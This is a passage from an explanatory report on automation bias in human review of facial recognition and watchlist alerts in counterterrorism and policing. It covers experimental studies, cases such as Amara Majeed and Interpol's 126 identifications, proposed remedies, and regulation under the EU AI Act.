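Most agencies rely on a person to reject the lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested how well people do this, using the software that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and eight candidates that the software had picked from a large passport database, and had to decide whether any of them was the same person. They made errors on more than half of the lists of adults and more than 60 per cent of the lists of children.

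In White's second experiment, passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. A group of specialist facial examiners with extensive training and experience outperformed both by 20 percentage points. In the test of Britain's police algorithm, the *Summary* reports that more than 99 per cent of searches returned the right person if he was in the database. But if reviewers then made mistakes on half of the lists, the whole procedure would succeed only about half the time.

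In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of pairs of faces, rather than search a list as White's participants had. Some saw a label stating that a computer or a person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The label shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. The shift was the same whether the label cited a computer or a person, although the volunteers said they distrusted human identification more.

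The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but not how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Suppose a reviewer who sees no label accepts 80 per cent of matching pairs and 20 per cent of non-matching pairs. Under the standard model of such judgements, a "same person" label could raise these figures to 89 and 33 per cent without changing her ability. If she reviewed 100 matching pairs and 1,000 non-matching pairs, she would then accept nine more of the matching pairs and about 130 more of the non-matching ones.

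This looks more like anchoring on an earlier answer than special deference to machines. It is still a problem for human review, since software normally chooses which suspects' faces reviewers see.

A displayed score can have the same influence. In an experiment published in 2025, psychologists showed 149 participants a picture of a supposed offender beside three candidates from a mock facial recognition search. They had randomly assigned the candidates high, medium and low confidence scores. Participants tended to think the face with the high score looked most like the offender. An analyst influenced this way could sincerely report that her own comparison supported the software's result.

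Reviewers can also defer too little to the system. In five experiments published in 2023, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock had people compare pairs of faces with help from a simulated system that was right more than 90 per cent of the time. The help made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people without help nearly always got right.

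White's examiners may have been better because of their training, because the job attracts and keeps talented people, or both. Natural ability varies. In 2025 James Dunn and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 37 "super-recognisers", people with exceptional memory for faces, and 68 others. They then gave neural networks only the parts of each face that a person had looked at. The networks identified faces better from the parts super-recognisers had looked at than from the parts the others had looked at, even when the amount of visible face was the same.

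P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested forensic examiners, super-recognisers and students on 20 difficult pairs of faces. They measured accuracy as the chance that a person would rate a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.93 for examiners, 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.68 for students. But the examiners had their usual tools and up to three months, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Together, these studies suggest that ability and long specialist training both help, but that daily use of the software alone does not. A border officer with 30 seconds to decide does not have the examiners' time or tools.

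### Amara Majeed and Mosab Abu Toha

On Easter Sunday 2019, suicide bombers killed more than 250 people in Sri Lanka. Four days later, the police published photographs of people they wanted to question. One picture, labelled with another woman's name, showed Amara Majeed, an American student at Brown University. The police admitted the mistake and withdrew her picture, but she had already received death threats.

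News reports attributed the error to facial recognition software, and writers on the technology often cite it as an example. The evidence that software was involved is weaker than the evidence for the mistake itself. The police did not publish the search, the score or the list of candidates, so outsiders cannot tell whether a facial recognition search returned Majeed's picture or an officer took it from the internet. She was a public campaigner whose photograph was easy to find. Even if software did select her, someone released the picture without establishing who she was or where she had been.

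Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet, was walking south through Gaza with his family in November 2023 when Israeli soldiers called him out of the crowd at a checkpoint. They blindfolded him and took him away for interrogation. They returned him to Gaza after about two days, and he said soldiers had beaten him. In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported, citing three unnamed Israeli intelligence officials, that cameras with facial recognition had identified him and that he was on a list of wanted people. He denied any link to Hamas. The Israeli military had said it questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between civilians and armed groups.

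On the newspaper's account, the software identified him correctly, although writers often group this case with false matches. The soldiers called him by his full name. If there was an error, it was in the list, and comparing his face with the stored photograph more carefully would only have confirmed the match. Because such lists are secret, errors in them are much harder to find than mistaken identities. In the same report, however, an Israeli officer said that the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

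### Interpol's 126 identifications

In June 2026, 28 officers and experts from 11 countries met in Tunis for a five-day operation to identify people in jihadist groups' online material. Interpol's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) reports that they extracted 108,076 facial images. AI tools removed duplicates and poor-quality images, leaving 6,362 to run through Interpol's facial recognition system, and Iraqi officers supplied hundreds more. By September, Interpol had made 126 identifications.

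The design avoids some of the problems above. Discarding bad images lowers the risk of false matches, and people who appear in jihadist propaganda are far more likely than airline passengers to be in a database of suspects. The 2 per cent yield also suggests that the system did not name every face.

Interpol states that trained officers and analysts reviewed and verified the AI's output. According to its general description of its facial recognition system, an officer examines the candidates by eye and records "potential candidate", "no candidate" or "inconclusive". The announcement does not include the number of candidates that officers rejected, indicate whether two officers examined each face separately, or mention any confirmation by fingerprints, documents or DNA. The 126 matches have no published error rate.

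The wording is stronger than this evidence supports. The headline refers to "terrorism suspects", but the text states that INTERPOL had identified 126 "Foreign Terrorist Fighters". A correct match establishes who is in a picture, but other evidence has to show what he was doing there. This matters because INTERPOL is adding the results to its databases, where police in other countries may see the label without the picture or the score. Some leads already support court proceedings, including a case against two detained men, and a court could at least examine the match.

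### What inspectors found in British policing

British police have the rule needed in these cases: investigators must treat results from the national database as intelligence, not evidence, and look for corroboration before they act. In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported that some investigators did not know the rule. Its inspection covered ordinary policing, not counterterrorism.

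CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the inspection, reports that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. A possible match may be the wrong person, so this figure does not measure accuracy. Inspectors found that in some cases officers "placed excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Forces also failed to record some searches, which makes it hard to find out later why someone became a suspect.

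This is automation bias among officers doing their normal work. Its cause may be less psychological than the experiments suggest, since an officer who believes that a match is evidence will rely on it too much even if she is attentive. The findings do not include a rate, so it is unclear whether this happened in one case in 10 or one in 1,000. Terrorism investigators may have better training and more time for each suspect, but they may also feel more pressure to act before they have corroboration.

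### Uneven errors and a disputed threshold

Weak checks affect some groups more than others. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the police database's algorithm, it measured how often a search returned someone when the person sought was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9 per cent, which POST also reports. At these rates, 10,000 such searches would wrongly return someone 4 times if they were for white people and 990 times if they were for Black women.

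A higher threshold would reduce the disparity, and police chiefs ordered one after learning of the results. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of losing leads, the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 per cent. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, so the complaint had some merit. But the reversal left human reviewers to remove errors that fell mainly on Asian and Black people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

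The *Summary* expresses confidence that visual checks protect the public from the bias. Inspectors later found those checks inadequate. POST reports that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

These errors are specific to one algorithm and setting. A second government *Summary* (2025) reports that the replacement algorithm can run at settings that give high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias" and promises it to forces from 2027. That description leaves out the condition about settings, although the dispute over the old threshold showed that settings matter.

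### Britain's legal plans

No British statute deals specifically with police facial recognition, but on 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would introduce one. Police would have to use the technology proportionately and on the basis of intelligence, and the technologies they use would need independent testing for bias. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using them. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies, and a statutory code of practice would set standards for police.

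Neil Basu, a former head of Counter Terrorism Policing, welcomed the plans, partly because a police officer would make the final decision. The inspectorate's findings show that this safeguard depends heavily on what the officer knows. In an audit report published in August and summarised in Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the regulator had also called for better training and clearer records of where images came from.

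William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the proposals but wants much more detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked what "meaningful oversight" would involve in practice, who would judge whether each technology works, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The government has yet to put the bill before Parliament.

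## Training, display design and human review as remedies

Researchers have tested ways to reduce automation bias since the 1990s, mostly on pilots, students and doctors. Their results partly answer Webster's question about what "meaningful oversight" would involve. A good remedy brings people closer to calibrated reliance rather than just making them more suspicious. Most remedies take time, and several reduce only one kind of error.

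### Warnings and practice with failures

The simplest remedy is to tell staff that automation bias exists. In the late 1990s Skitka tried this in her flight simulator with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and told a second that they had to. She taught a third group what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59.

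Only the third group, which received the full explanation, did significantly better than the others. Ordering people to check had little effect, as did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction on the screen. The full explanation made no difference to omission errors.

People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being warned that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

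In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail in training. The groups were small (roughly eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), so the size of the effect is uncertain. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well. The first group had learned from one real failure what the second had learned in training, but for a security service a real failure could mean a missed attacker.

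The practice did not reduce commission errors. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, trainees who had seen the aid give false diagnoses checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no more watchful when it gave none. An agency would therefore have to show its trainees both kinds of error, such as a harmless salesman with a high score and a real courier with a low one.

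Checking more is not always enough either. About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. The results above are compatible with this, since training reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Recent medical studies support their caution. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced.

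Training in how AI works does not eliminate automation bias either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of such training. Doctors who received wrong AI advice in three of six cases scored about 73 per cent, while those whose advice contained no planted errors scored 85 per cent. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial does not show whether training helps, and neither does the comparison between West Point cadets and the public.

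### Answering for accuracy or for speed

People might check more if they had to answer for the result. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a flight simulator showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for their speed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result from a simulated combat task with 52 students. Those with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those with one that was right 80 per cent, but accountability eliminated the difference.

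The effect of accountability is weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied airline pilots and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that they also made fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case a manager could not produce the same behaviour by telling staff they are responsible. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on selecting job applicants, people checked the system's output more when told about its errors, but not when told that they were responsible.

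What an agency holds staff accountable for probably matters more than the reminder itself. An agency that counts how many alerts each analyst closes per hour holds her accountable for speed. If it holds an inquiry only after an attack, she has good reason to confirm every alert. She needs to be accountable for both false positives and missed cases, and for how she reached a decision as well as how it turned out. Judging by outcomes alone can also be unfair. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) warns that managers may blame users for bad outcomes even when the users were right to trust a system that performs much better than they do.

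Akue's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, a British master's project listed by the College of Policing, aims to measure whether AI reduces analysts' sense of responsibility. It asks people with law-enforcement or intelligence experience to assess an ambiguous terrorism case with five suspicious signs, such as travel and online searches, each of which has a possible innocent explanation. Four of the five groups also see a simulated AI risk score.

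The College's listing gives no results. Akue seeks at least 120 responses, or about 24 per group, enough to detect a large difference between two groups but not a modest one. The case has no right answer, so the study can show whether a score changes people's decisions or sense of responsibility, but not whether they were wrong to follow it.

### Showing doubt on the screen

After training, people still have to remember that a tool can fail, but a good display can show them when it is likely to. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on their aircraft. All of them knew how reliable it was overall, and half also saw a continually updated indication of its confidence. Over 28 simulated approaches, the pilots who saw this indication had significantly fewer stalls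 caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

In a related 2001 experiment, Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared a display that showed where ice was forming with one that showed pilots what to do about it. Both displays improved pilots' performance when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. A counterterrorism screen could likewise show "travel pattern resembles known couriers" without adding "recommend surveillance", so that the analyst has to decide what the resemblance justifies.

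A display of the model's confidence may help an analyst less than it helps a pilot. Pilots get quick feedback because they can feel how the aircraft responds, while an analyst may wait years to find out whether a high-confidence score was right. The displayed confidence also has to be accurate, because showing high scores for the wrong people will make analysts more likely to trust the model's errors.

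A range can show how far a score might move with better evidence. In five experiments on public statistics with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that numerical ranges made readers see figures as less certain but reduced their trust only slightly. This suggests that showing a range would not cause the distrust that agencies may fear. The experiments did not test whether people made better decisions.

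The screen should also list missing evidence, because people rarely notice it themselves. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. Removing several major causes from the diagram should have raised the share that people assigned to "all other problems" from about 8 to 47 per cent, but it rose to only 14 per cent. An analyst who sees three suspicious phone contacts may similarly give little thought to the calls that the service never collected. A line such as "records cover two weeks of the past year" would at least prompt the analyst to consider them.

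If a screen shows every range, gap and test result, the important ones will be hard to find. Hughes and colleagues recommend showing a plain assessment first and technical detail on request. They also propose short, optional expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, which might help the officials in their exercise who did not know what to ask.

### Why explanations can backfire

Many developers add explanations so that users can see why a system made a recommendation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. People did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

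Clinicians have had similar trouble. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023; also discussed in *AI Consilium*, 2026) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement, even though the highlights sometimes covered areas unrelated to the disease.

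Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people mainly solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze alone.

Some alerts are much easier to explain usefully than others. An officer who reads "The name matches but the date of birth differs by four years" can check the discrepancy in a minute. "The score is high because of unusual travel" gives her a reason to believe the alert but no quick way to test it. She would have to investigate the journeys herself, which the software was supposed to save her from doing.

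Asking staff whether they like the explanations will not reveal which kind of explanation they are getting. In Hood's study, people said they relied more on an AI when its explanations were better, but their choices showed no such increase.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another approach is to have the analyst study the evidence and record her own judgement before the software shows its output. Psychologists call measures like this cognitive forcing because they interrupt automatic acceptance and make people think. A forced pause works similarly.

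In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of initially withholding an AI's suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

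The forcing measures reduced the share of participants who followed wrong advice from 64 to 48 per cent. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The results for right advice, which the paper does not report, are derived from its other figures and the AI's 75 per cent accuracy.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
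| AI's advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when the advice was right. Since the advice was right three times out of four, these effects nearly cancelled out. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy once more than about a fifth of the advice was wrong. That favours its use in counterterrorism, where most alerts are false, although an agency that fears a missed attacker far more than a false positive would give more weight to the five-point loss.

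Even with the forcing measures, participants who received wrong advice did much worse than those who had no AI. The experiment found no significant difference between the three measures, so it cannot show whether answering first works better than waiting.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, a task fairly close to assessing a terrorism suspect. Forcing measures may therefore fail on hard predictions, where reviewers most need help because their own first judgement is little better than a guess.

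Staff may also resent a forced pause. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. A 30-second pause per case would add less than six minutes to the day of an officer with eleven cases, but it would be unworkable for a battery crew with a minute to identify a missile.

### Second reviewers, planted errors and logs

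Suppose that a reviewer confirms 90 per cent of correct alerts and 20 per cent of false ones. If a second, equally accurate reviewer must also agree, and the two make errors independently, together they will confirm only 4 per cent of false alerts, but also only 81 per cent of correct ones. The agency will therefore miss more real cases, as well as spending more on salaries.

A second reviewer who sees the first verdict and simply agrees with it adds no independent check. The examiners who wrongly matched Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint are an example. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. But the second student also had to solve multiplication problems, so a partner with no other duties might have helped more. To make a second review independent, an agency should hide the first verdict from the second reviewer and, if possible, provide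 different evidence.

Planted test cases can show a service whether its reviewers catch errors. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, partly because people tend to overlook rare items. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching simulated baggage missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* similarly proposes that organisations deliberately plant mistakes in AI advice and check whether staff catch them.

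A test with too few planted cases can miss a serious error rate. A reviewer who rejects 30 false alerts out of 30 might still accept nearly 10 per cent of false alerts, because someone with that rate would pass such a test about once in 20 attempts (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Yet in the example of ten million travellers, accepting 1 per cent of alerts unread doubled the number of false positives. To rule out a 1 per cent rate with the same confidence, she would have to judge about 300 planted cases without a mistake. An agency could pool results across a team, but it would then learn less about each person. It must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted alert.

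Logs of overrides are cheaper, but the rate at which reviewers agree with a tool is hard to interpret without knowing the tool's accuracy. Confirming 70 out of 100 alerts might be excellent if the tool is right 70 per cent of the time. But if later checks show that only ten of the 100 alerts were correct, at least 60 of the confirmations were wrong. The log should therefore record the reviewer's initial judgement, the evidence she opened and, if known, the eventual outcome.

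If reviewers must give a written reason only when they overrule the system, agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove that incentive to agree.

### Krebs's proposals and British guidance

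Krebs proposes showing decision-makers when interpreters disagree about a tool's output and requiring agencies to state the limits of each technology they use. Both proposals address masking. In the war room where the attack on the Al-Samouni house was ordered, the first proposal would have meant asking several people separately what the men in the drone image were carrying.

Showing disagreement among image interpreters helps a commander judge how reliable their reading is. A commander who hears only "the team thinks they are rockets" cannot tell whether the team was unanimous or split. Suppose that three interpreters each have a 70 per cent chance of reading an image correctly, that only two readings are possible and that their errors are independent. All three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7 per cent, so a unanimous reading is correct about 93 per cent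 of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is correct only 70 per cent of the time.

Interpreters who discuss the image first, or who all expect rockets, will agree more often without being right more often, so they should write down their readings before they talk. Disagreement will be common (63 per cent of cases in this example), so commanders who wait for unanimity will often be unable to act.

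A statement of limits helps most when it applies to the decision at hand. The statement "Infrared does not show colour" would help a gunship crew looking for a red cross. A general warning that imagery can mislead would probably help as little as Skitka's "Verify" prompt. Krebs reports no experiment on either proposal, so the case for them rests on related studies and on the past failures she examined.

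The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gives more practical advice in *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023). It tells organisations to ask where their data came from, why they were produced and what might cause the analysis to fail. Crime records, for example, partly reflect which incidents officers chose to write down, and an informal conversation that prevents an offence leaves no data. The guidance also recommends that systems be transparent about how they reach their answers and that analysts help define how the organisation evaluates a tool.

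Dstl recommends trying tools with real users on real problems, because laboratory experiments were less helpful than its researchers had hoped. Military analysts are scarce, and they seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The guidance suggests questionnaires on workload and trust, and says it is fine to ask users how well they think a system works even if they misjudge their own performance. Their answers can reveal a confusing screen but not automation bias, since people who defer too much to a tool may be satisfied with it. Detecting that bias would require planting cases with known answers among the users' work.

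The guidance also warns against replacing healthy scepticism with "overwhelming self-doubt". Any programme that keeps telling analysts how biased they are risks doing this, and an analyst who no longer trusts her own reading of a case has little reason to overrule a machine.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties fall on providers and user organisations, although Akue's project description states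 that the Act makes the human operator fully accountable.

Awareness is a modest goal, because it reduced only commission errors in Skitka's experiment. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, requiring at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration and border control, the settings where counterterrorism officers would most often need it.

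The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A police force that uses a high-risk tool to investigate terrorism may therefore have to follow Article 14, while an intelligence service using the same software would not. A tool used for both law enforcement and national security falls under the Act.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement and border control. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to deal with older systems.

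The main international text on the subject for armed forces is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding. It also does not specify what the training should contain or how to test whether it works, so a state could satisfy the wording with a lecture.

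### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting a tool's mistakes. He concluded that the policies therefore give false reassurance. They allow governments to adopt flawed tools on the grounds that a person will catch the errors, and to blame that person for missing them.

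Some agencies in this field have behaved as Green predicts. DHS cited human review when it concluded that tools did not affect people's rights. The British government relied on visual checks of facial matches, and inspectors later found those checks inadequate. Kahn similarly argues that the phrase "human-in-the-loop" creates a false sense of security about military AI.

Green would keep people involved in decisions. He would also require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could use the tool only after the public or its representatives approved the plan.

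The best evidence against his first step comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that staff there were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them. Germany's passenger reviewers, who can check dates of birth, also catch many false matches. People can evidently catch a machine's errors when they have independent evidence and time to use it.

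The Pennsylvania result weakens Green's claim that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms, but it strengthens his demand for evidence about each tool. It gives no reason to trust a reviewer who has only 20 seconds or sees only the data behind the alert. The Court of Justice's conditions for passenger screening show that an oversight rule can limit a tool's use as well as justify it.

Secrecy is the harder problem for Green's proposal. A security service cannot publish its detection methods for public debate, and it may need a new tool within days. A parliamentary committee or judge with security clearance could examine the test results instead, and could let the service use a tool temporarily in an emergency. This would be less democratic than Green wants, but the service would still have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

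### One watchlist alert, step by step

Suppose that airport software flags an arriving passenger because his name and year of birth match an entry on a terrorist watchlist. From past cases, the agency knows that 12 out of every 400 such alerts, or 3 per cent, identify the right person. (All the figures here are invented.)

The officer has trained on old cases, including false matches with high scores and a case in which the software missed a listed man because his name was spelled differently. She first sees the passenger's details beside the list entry, without a score or the word "match". She records whether she thinks they are the same person and how sure she is.

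The screen shows the alert only after that. It shows that the name and year of birth match, that the entry has no photograph, and that 3 per cent of similar alerts have been correct. It recommends no action. The officer then looks for evidence that the software did not use, in this case the full date of birth in the listing agency's file.

Suppose the full date agrees in 95 per cent of correct matches and 5 per cent of false ones. Among 400 alerts, it will agree for about 11 of the 12 listed people and 19 of the 388 others. If this passenger's date agrees, the chance that he is the listed man rises from 3 to about 37 per cent. If it differs, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent and she lets him go, accepting that this rule will occasionally release a listed man.

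About 31 of the 400 alerts go to a second officer, who compares fingerprints or another independent record without seeing her colleague's conclusion. Because she handles only one alert in 13, the agency can give her more time for each.

If the fingerprints match, the officers know who the passenger is, but not whether he belongs on the list. The agency that listed him must promptly tell them how old its evidence is, what is missing and whether its analysts disagreed about him. A single disputed tip from six years ago might justify a few questions, but it would not justify detention, even if the officers were certain of his identity.

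Both officers log their first views, their final decisions and a short reason, whether they accept or reject the alert. Their supervisors judge them on the quality of those decisions, not the number of passengers they process. The agency adds the outcome later to keep the 3 per cent figure current. If the passenger turns out to be somebody else, it records that too, so that the same entry does not stop him on his next trip. The agency also plants false alerts in the queue to test its staff.
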